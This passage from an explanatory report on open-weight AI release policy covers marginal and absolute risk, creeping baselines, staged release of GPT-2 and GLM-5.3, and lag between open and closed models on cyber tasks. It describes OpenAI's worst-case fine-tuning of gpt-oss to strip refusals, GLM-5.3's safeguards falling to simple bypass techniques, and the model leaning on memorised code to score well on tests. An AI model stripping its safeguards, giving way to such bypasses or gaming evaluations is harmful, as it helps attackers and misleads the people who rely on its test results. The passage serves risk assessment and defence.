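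When Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of the analyses incomplete. They concluded that none of the six established an added risk on its own, not that the studies were wrong. Much of the disagreement arose because researchers were addressing different steps. For example, showing that a model can write a convincing scam email provides evidence about the threat, but doesn't establish whether spam filters would catch the email.

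The first step is still a weak point. Zhang finds that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague or unstated, and proposes that developers specify six attributes before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The result depends heavily on these attributes, since a model might transform what a lone amateur can do but add nothing for a state laboratory.

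The framework alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say that it doesn't compare the benefits of a release with its risks, account for what people lose if a developer withholds the model, or cover unforeseen dangers.

### An invented example

Suppose that 1,000 people want to commit a serious crime, and 10 of them succeed with existing tools. If a developer offers its new model only through hosted access, 11 succeed, because the host blocks or bans most of the others. If the developer publishes the weights, 15 succeed. These figures are invented, and nobody has figures this good for a real threat.

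Publishing the model's weights therefore adds 5 crimes to those that existing tools already allow. Hosting the model adds 1, so hosting it instead of publishing the weights prevents 4. An analyst deciding whether to restrict the weights needs this difference, because hosting is the realistic alternative. The estimate for hosting also needs its own evidence. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe, and researchers have removed safeguards through the fine-tuning services that hosts themselves offer.

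Now a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

| | If the developer keeps its model private | If it hosts the model | If it publishes the weights | Measured risk added by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's release | 10 succeed | 11 succeed | 15 succeed | 5 |
| After the rival's release | 15 succeed | 15 succeed | 15 succeed | 0 |

The attackers can use the rival's model, so the baseline has risen from 10 successful attackers to 15. The developer can now publish its own model and truthfully report that doing so added no successful attackers, even though five more succeed than before.

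Blame depends on the order of release. The first developer to publish adds 5 to the risk and the second adds 0, even if their models are identical. If each expects the other to publish, both can call their own contribution negligible, although together they cause the whole increase.

Timing also affects how much a restriction is worth. If the figures are yearly and the rival will publish in three months whatever anyone else does, hosting averts 4 crimes a year for a quarter of a year, which is 1 crime. How long such a head start lasts in practice has to be measured.

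### The baseline that creeps upward

A rule that limits only the risk added by each release can still permit a very large total increase. Suppose a developer may release any model that enables at most 5 more people to succeed at a harmful task. If 10 people could already succeed, the first release can raise the total to 15 and the second to 20. After ten such releases the total is 60, six times the original number, even though every release complied with the rule.

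The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as a "boiling frog" problem, in which many small increases in risk lead to an unacceptably dangerous technology without anyone deciding to accept it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope, and objects particularly to judging each open-weight release against the last one, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models if the total risk turns out to be too high.

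One remedy is to use a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. If risk is measured from a fixed starting point of 10, the second release in the series above would add 10 and fail. Developers' safety policies use baselines inconsistently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise found no shared baseline across organisations, so two companies can report the "marginal risk" of similar models but measure different quantities.

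Some companies have written the moving baseline into their rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework let the company adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. Under its own policy, Anthropic would also argue for government regulation in such a case.

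Williams and colleagues think these judgements are harder than the policies suggest. A company must establish that the rival model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would leave total risk about the same. It often lacks the information to establish the first two, and the third is true only for some kinds of harm. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, harm grows with the number of users, so a second chatbot that does the same adds to the harm. Attackers can also combine two models with different strengths to do more than either model would allow. In the invented example, the zero added risk after the rival's release is therefore a best case. A second model that is easier to run or makes fewer mistakes might raise the total from 15 to 16.

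*marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects the marginal-risk approach entirely. It compares AI developers to a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses with poor security. If the laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the essay argues, it can't excuse itself by pointing to another laboratory that is just as careless.

The analogy works for accidents, because each leaky laboratory adds another chance of a leak. It works less well for deliberate misuse of a capability that is already public, because an attacker who has downloaded one suitable model usually gains little from a second with the same ability. A reader of the essay made a related point. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superhuman AI, and whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of causing catastrophe. The total risk is about 89%. With two developers it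 is about 86%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The calculation is correct, but the small increase is not reassuring, because it is small only when the risk from the other two is already so high.

### Restrictions that avert nothing

The best defence of the moving baseline is that it measures what a developer's own decision will change. In the example, once the rival's model is out, keeping an equal model closed prevents no crimes. But hospitals that can't send records to an outside company still lose a model they could run themselves, and researchers lose one whose internals they could study. A fixed baseline would count 5 crimes against the developer that it can no longer prevent.

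AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues more broadly that restriction should be a last resort, and that the decision should depend on confidence in the risk estimate as well as its size. In its view, holding the best models back on thin evidence would leave every business and public agency renting from a few large firms. By then, people had shared more than 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, which suggests how much work depends on access to weights. The article would still accept requiring frontier developers to get outside tests before release, share the findings with government institutes and document why they decided to publish.

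Withholding a model's weights may hold back safety research. *when is it important that open weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that open-weight models at the capability level it discusses reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because researchers outside AI companies can retrain them freely and study their internals. The post concedes that the same access could speed up work on making models more capable, which would probably be bad.

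These drawbacks are real, but AI Frontiers' factual premise has held up poorly. It claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model might meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

The ideas of a creeping baseline and of restrictions that seem to have no downside are compatible, because a developer can report both added and total risk. The added risk, measured against what is available today, bears on whether a developer should withhold its model. The total risk, measured against a fixed year, bears on whether society needs better defences or rules that bind every developer at once. In the example, a lone company with "0 added, 5 in total" has little reason to withhold, but a government with the same figures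 has a reason to act before the next release raises the total to 10. The LessWrong essay's most persuasive point is that if every company treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed, nobody tries to negotiate a limit that would keep the total down.

### When it pays to wait

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats the fact that nobody can recall published weights as a defining feature of open-weight risk. A developer who publishes a model's weights therefore gives up the option of keeping the model closed, which has value when more evidence about the risk is on its way.

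Suppose a developer is hosting a model and doesn't know whether releasing its weights would add 2 crimes a year or 20, but thinks the two equally likely. People value the benefits of a year of open weights as highly as preventing 12 crimes, and the model will be useful for five years.

The developer expects publishing today to add 11 crimes a year, the average of 2 and 20. The benefits would offset 12 crimes a year, so the net benefit of publishing is equivalent to preventing 1 crime a year, or 5 over five years. A developer that looked only at the average would publish.

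But suppose a three-month test will reveal which case is true. If opening adds only 2 crimes, the developer publishes and gains 10 a year for the remaining four and three-quarter years, a total of 47.5. If it adds 20, the developer keeps hosting and neither gains nor loses. The two outcomes are equally likely, so waiting has an expected value of 23.75, nearly five times that of publishing today. Waiting is better only because it lets the developer avoid the bad case, which could not be reversed after publication.

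The result depends on three conditions that often aren't met. First, the test must be able to change the decision. If it can't distinguish 2 from 20, the developer has given up three months of benefits for nothing. Second, the test must finish before somebody else publishes an equally capable model, because after that the delay no longer prevents the harm. Third, the delay must have an end date. The need for more evidence can justify a delay when a named test will report in March, but if no test is under way, the delay is effectively a ban that nobody has had to justify.

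Z.ai, which wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, offers its own GLM-5.3 as an example. Citing dual-use risks, the company first let vetted security partners examine the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Anthropic still judged the model dangerous in its September report. Delaying release gives a developer time to collect evidence, but competitors may still disagree about what that evidence shows.

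### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI made the most detailed public attempt to measure these things. On 5 August 2025, it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Beyond the Binary* records that OpenAI had postponed the release once, citing safety concerns.

Developers of open-weight models had usually tested whether the model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that such tests measure only the version the developer publishes, which an attacker will change. So the OpenAI researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

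The team assumed an attacker with technical experts, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals down to nearly 0% without damaging its other abilities. They also used reinforcement learning to train the model on the dangerous subjects themselves. The biology training included expert questions, laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find, and practice in searching the web. The cybersecurity training used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

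OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, its own closed model, which it had already judged to be below the High level in both fields. It also compared them with those of the best open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the harmful training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Little or none |
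| Compared with o3 | One point better on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, worse on OpenAI's other tests | Below o3 |
| Compared with open-weight models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Hardest tests | Worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols | No model completed a simulated network attack without hints |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used the findings to assess whether an attacker could bring the model up to the High level and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High. On the second question, OpenAI found that at least one existing open model came close to matching the model on most tests, and it published the weights.

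The comparison with o3 supports a claim about gpt-oss's absolute danger. Since o3 was below the High line, a weaker model should be too. But gpt-oss could be weaker than o3 and still be riskier, because OpenAI can watch o3's users and close their accounts. An open model of equal ability would be more dangerous than o3, as with the 11 and the 15 in the invented example. Only the comparison with other open models estimates how much risk the release added.

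The baseline also changed during the second comparison. OpenAI started with DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main rival. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that the harmfully trained gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek's model, by about 3 to 5 points on average when both could search the web. When Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison, and they were competitive with its model. The added risk had shrunk within weeks because two Chinese companies had released their models first.

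The result may be less trustworthy because OpenAI wanted to release the model and also designed and judged the tests. It did ask for outside criticism, and METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang submitted 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent.

Some of the weaknesses make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same harmful training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and probably overstated the gap. Other weaknesses have the opposite effect. Their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple, so a better attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work. When every model scores zero on a simulated network attack, the result is reassuring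 about that generation of models but can't be used to rank them.

Within those limits, the decision looks sound for that model in that month, but we can infer little from it about the much stronger open models of late 2026. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, none of them a clear jump, could push open models to High or beyond, and that developers should therefore consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They also thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

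### Rules that tie openness to capability

Case-by-case testing leaves each developer to choose its own baseline and judge its own results. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants common rules instead. Its paper *Beyond the Binary* objects that one company can consider a model too dangerous to publish while another releases a comparable model with minimal testing. For example, Anthropic flagged its Opus 4 for possible help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, yet DeepSeek released the weights of its updated R1, which scored higher on general ability. The think tank admits that general scores don't measure the same thing as Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests, so the example shows inconsistent practice more than a known danger.

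One proposal would let a developer open a model to the extent that it had demonstrated the model's safety. Most models would stay fully open. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, through an application process like the one for UK Biobank medical data. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment that lets them use the model without receiving its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

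Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. In some countries, they would also work with security agencies that can contribute secret information. The evidence could be a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about a model's safety to supporting results. The think tank does not specify the thresholds.

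If judges took "demonstrated safety" literally, no very capable model would pass. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Judges would have to decide how much doubt to tolerate, and experts differ on that. *Beyond the Binary* describes two reports on AI and biology, from the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation. Both concluded that today's systems couldn't automate a biological attack, but they conveyed very different levels of urgency, partly because they studied different kinds of AI.

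Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, set out a more formal scheme in the autumn of 2026. They sort systems into three tiers:

- AI for Learning consists of deliberately limited models for education, with open weights and anonymous use.
- AI for Exploration covers research and business. Weaker models may be open, while stronger ones require registration, proof of identity and monitoring.
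- Full-Scale Frontier AI is available only to vetted organisations, and nobody outside can download the weights.

An assessor scores each system 1, 2 or 3 on four scales: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combined measure of intended use and demonstrated safety. The system's tier is its highest score, T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S). A system that scores 2 for capability but 3 for autonomy, because it can work for long periods without supervision, goes in the top tier even if its declared purpose is educational.

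Toh and Jain also define the broadest access a system may have as the level at which expected risk reaches a tolerance set by a regulator. Because this limit applies to total risk, it wouldn't creep upward with each release. But it is difficult to calculate. Williams and colleagues note that absolute risk is much harder to estimate than relative risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances.

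Toh and Jain would use training compute as a rough minimum indicator, then general benchmarks, but would give the most weight to evidence from tests for dangerous abilities. For open weights, they consider the most important safety test to be whether the safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. They want an independent body, preferably a national safety institute, to certify the tiers, and an international organisation to publish common criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols.

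The "highest score wins" rule produces some odd results. It puts a system offered for running critical infrastructure in the top tier because of its purpose, even if its abilities are modest. A small model that helps a water company schedule its pumps would therefore have to stay closed, although publishing it might barely help an attacker. The risk is that the model schedules the pumps badly, and keeping its weights closed does little to prevent that.

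The scheme also does not deal well with capabilities that are already public. Toh and Jain would keep the weights of any model "at or near the frontier" off the public internet, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best closed models and anyone can download it. A certifier in Washington or Brussels could still put an equally capable local model in the top tier, but by the arithmetic of the invented example, doing so would prevent little or no harm. Toh and Jain accept that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless, and they claim only that their scheme would make such releases rarer and more expensive.

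Tse and colleagues handle this better because they use both kinds of baseline. They sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for no release. Fixed "red lines" for dangers such as biological weapons set the limit, but the amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one that equals them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only light checks. Developers should assess what a well-resourced attacker could do with the weights, as OpenAI did, and periodically review whether small additions to risk have accumulated.

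| | Who decides | Main evidence | What happens when a rival publishes an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Binary* | Developers, to standards from safety institutes and specialists | Threat-specific tests and a safety case | Not specified |
| Toh and Jain | An independent certifier | Tests for dangerous abilities, autonomy, field of use and resistance to tampering | The model stays in its tier |
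| Tse and colleagues | Mainly the developer, with outside audits for the strongest models | Worst-case fine-tuning and comparison with existing models | Added risk falls, but the red lines still apply |

The light checks for weaker models could let the baseline rise again as the best closed models improve. A model "well below" the best closed ones in 2028 may be more capable than anything available today, so catching dangerous models would depend mostly on the red lines and periodic reviews. Developers applying these would often have to decide whether to stop their own products, and Z.ai, which helped write the rules, is one of those developers.

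## Releasing a model in stages

A developer that can't yet tell whether a model is safe to publish can release it gradually. This gives the developer time to see how people misuse an early or limited version, and gives others time to build defences, such as repairs to insecure programs or software that detects fake text. If the evidence suggests the model is unsafe, the developer can still stop before publishing the weights.

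These purposes conflict. The developer can observe misuse only by giving the model to some people who might misuse it, but defences are easiest to build while only the defenders have it. The option to stop is also of little use unless the developer knows beforehand what evidence would make it stop.

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, often plausibly. OpenAI worried that people would use it for disinformation and spam, so in February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions. It released the other three about three months apart.

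| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper describing the model |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and a model card |

Before the last release, OpenAI let four research groups study the largest version. Cornell University examined how readily people believe generated text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the text after someone fine-tuned the model. In August, OpenAI wrote that it expected to publish the largest version in a few months. It said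 that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan, but it set no threshold for either.

The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the one with 774 million scored 6.72, and the largest scored 6.91. Each version has roughly twice as many parameters as the one before, but the first doubling added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI said this small last increase made it more inclined to release the largest version. But OpenAI was comparing that version with one it had itself released three months earlier, so its reasoning is open to the objection about creeping baselines. The increase over the 355-million version was 0.84 points.

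An earlier Cornell experiment compared GPT-2's articles with real ones. In one group of readers, 72% judged the generated articles credible, compared with 83% for *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the better generated articles, as a propagandist presumably would.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each.

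Detection was the main defence under development, but it was not accurate enough. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the text from the largest version, while the company thought a usable system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the human posts will flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones. About five in six of the flagged posts will then be human-written. With both error rates at 0.1%, only about one in eleven would be. OpenAI published the detector for researchers to study, although this also helped people who wanted to evade it.

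Critics complained that OpenAI had held back a model without showing that it was dangerous. The company's findings largely support this criticism. The Cornell scores measured whether readers found the text credible, and the Middlebury study showed that an extremist could adapt the model. Neither showed that a propagandist who already had human writers would achieve much more by using GPT-2. In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases.

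Nine months without clear signs of misuse don't prove that GPT-2 was harmless, however. Spammers may have found the model useless, they may have found only the weaker early versions useless, or someone may have misused it without being noticed. OpenAI conceded that it couldn't know of every threat.

By the end, the delay also restricted little, because others had built similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2 by November. OpenAI kept to its timetable anyway to give the field a complete example of a staged release. The example had some influence. Hugging Face decided not to publish a large GPT-2-style model of its own, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the largest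 versions of a similar system called GROVER.

### From sizes of model to groups of users

Releasing the smaller versions of a model first works only if they help people anticipate what the larger ones can do. That was a fair assumption for GPT-2, whose versions differed mainly in the number of parameters.

"Staged release" now usually refers to hosted models, and the term is used more loosely. A developer gives a few people access, watches what they do, fixes the problems it can and then lets in more people. It might hold back fine-tuning, or tools that let the model act on its own, until a later stage. Early users get the model itself rather than a weaker one, and the developer can reverse any stage. In 2019, OpenAI could have cancelled later stages but couldn't have taken back the models it had already released.

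The looser meaning makes it easy to call any restricted launch a first stage, even if the developer hasn't planned a second. It's unclear how much staging adds when a new model is only slightly better than what the public already has and the developer tests and monitors it well. The case for staging is stronger when the new model is much more capable than what is already available.

Claude Mythos Preview was such a jump. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It offered the model to selected defenders through a scheme called Project Glasswing. The research group Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at developing exploits, which are programs or techniques that turn a security hole into a working attack. The restriction would give defenders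 a head start only until someone published an equally capable model.

### GLM-5.3 in 2026

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted to test and strengthen its controls first. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

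Z.ai combined the two kinds of staging, offering limited access first and a download afterwards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it also planned to restrict the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

Z.ai's own figures, in its model card *GLM-5.3*, show where the model was strong and compare it with its predecessor. Baptista and Chen give the scores for Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model that only vetted organisations can use.

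| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at turning them into attacks. Even so, it had improved greatly in the two months since GLM-5.2. The two GLM models share a base model, so all of the improvement came from later training. OpenAI's 2019 method, which uses a small version of a model to anticipate the dangers of a larger one, would have given no warning here. The model card describes the cyber ability as emergent and says it developed "faster than we expected". That seems hard to reconcile with Axios' report that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks.

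Z.ai published the weights after the two weeks, under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register to use their most capable models for security work. Hugging Face has recorded about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month, and other people have posted 37 compressed versions. After the release, Z.ai could still reserve sensitive functions for verified users on its own service, but not on copies that other people run.

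Several outside groups then tested the model. On 17 September, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

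Fasano and colleagues were more critical of the safeguards. Simple techniques bypassed them in most of the simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they accepted that it would also help defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an incentive to present its own restrictions as justified.

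Testers with less at stake found much the same. The security firm Irregular set GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks, each with many dependent steps. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). It still trailed the leading closed models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that the model was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, consistent with Z.ai's own claim (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

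Irregular also found a reason to discount some of the high scores. When it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, the model had often memorised the original code. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, but it would not help an attacker find an unknown hole in a company's private software. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so this affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between models.

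Some open-weight models had weak safeguards before GLM-5.3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks when the British and American institutes tested it together in July. GLM-5.3 was more capable, with similarly weak safeguards.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days later. The two-week delay extends the gap to about 143 days, or 4.7 months. During that time, defenders with access to Mythos Preview could look for security holes while attackers had no open-weight model of similar ability.

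The figure assumes the two models are equals. They nearly were on Anthropic's exploit test, with 50 successes against 56. But if the comparison is with Mythos 5, GLM-5.3 didn't end the head start, because it was still far behind at building attacks.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models usually lag closed ones by four to seven months. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, the institute gives an open-weight model a set of cyber tasks, finds the closed model that did about as well, and counts the months between their releases.

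AISI used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a technically minded novice to work for an expert with ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep track of a long task.

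| Comparison | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: open-weight models of January to September 2025 | Cyber ability | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI: GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI: GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI: GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview | Building exploits | 4.7 months |
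| Raschka: Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models | General test scores | 93 days |

The overall figure for GLM-5.2 comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI also found that the model matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, and AISI found the same on the short tasks.

AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the big jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. In late July, it looked as if that might take a while. Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model the two institutes had tested, scored 32% on ExploitBench and never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Three weeks later, Z.ai announced a model that scored 54.4%. Open-weight models still trailed closed ones by about as long as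 they had before the jump, but anyone who had used Kimi K3's results to judge how much time was left would have badly overestimated it.

The change can be sharper when the open-weight model arrives if it is also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. An attacker who can afford many more attempts may succeed with a model that usually fails.

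### Whether two weeks are worth having

Z.ai's two-week delay was poorly suited to observing misuse because only vetted security partners had the model during that time. They could report faults but were the people least likely to use it for attacks.

It doesn't seem to have improved the safeguards much either. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring exist only where Z.ai or another host runs them. The training is built into the weights, but Anthropic's tests suggest it was easy to defeat, and users can remove it by fine-tuning.

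Z.ai gave an approximate release date at the start but didn't name any test result that would stop the release. In 2019, OpenAI had at least said what kinds of evidence could change its plans. Z.ai may have had an internal threshold, but outsiders can't tell whether any result during the two weeks could have stopped the release.

The remaining possible benefit is time for defence. Z.ai's delay did hold something back, because no equally capable open-weight model was available that August. OpenAI could not claim the same in November 2019. But two weeks is short. If a company installs security updates on one day each month, the chance that a given two-week period includes that day is a little under a half, and the update helps only if someone has already found the vulnerability and written the fix. Over the full 143 days, the same company would have four or five update days. Anthropic's restriction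 and the time Z.ai took to catch up account for 129 of the 143 days, and Z.ai's delay accounts for the other 14.

The delay also did little harm, since legitimate users had to wait only two weeks for the download. It was probably worthwhile, even though its effect was modest. A longer delay would be harder to judge. Z.ai argued that advanced defensive tools should also be available to small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, and not only to organisations that a few closed-model companies select. People left out of Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview's head start to search their own code, though they could benefit from repairs that others made. Postponing GLM-5.3 kept it from these defenders as well as from attackers. Z.ai partly addressed this by opening OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for security holes, on the day of the announcement,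 according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Such a service lets outsiders begin their repairs before anyone can download the weights.

Delaying the spread of a dangerous model by four or five months is useful if people use the time to prepare, even if the spread is certain. A column in Lawfare calls keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. The column seems right about where things are heading, since every lag in the table is under a year. But preparation takes time, so its argument counts against a restriction only if nobody uses the delay to prepare.

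By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It does weaken the more alarming forecasts. But as with GPT-2, the lack of reported attacks is hard to interpret, because attackers run the model on their own machines, and a victim who finds an intruder may never learn which model the intruder used.

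During a head start, the most valuable work for defenders is routine searching and patching. Those with access to the restricted model have to search the most widely used software first, and Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 security holes by the time GLM-5.3 arrived. Maintainers then need enough people to write and test the fixes, and everyone who runs the software has to install them. Chmura expected attackers to concentrate on known holes that organisations hadn't yet patched, and to exploit holes sooner and sooner after their discovery.

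Organisations outside the restricted schemes can still do a lot before the open-weight model arrives. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged them to invest in basic security and to use AI in their own defence. The simulated networks that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 attacked had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so an organisation that watches its network and responds quickly is a harder target than those networks were. Organisations should do this work now, because GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5 at building attacks, but the next open-weight model may not be far behind.

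## Giving more capability to verified users

Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for everyone except a few partners, then released it to everyone at once. A developer that hosts its model can instead keep a restriction for the public and lift it for people it has checked. Under such a tiered scheme, the model refuses to write a working attack on a piece of software for a stranger but helps a security tester with an approved account.

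### Why vetting works better for hosted models

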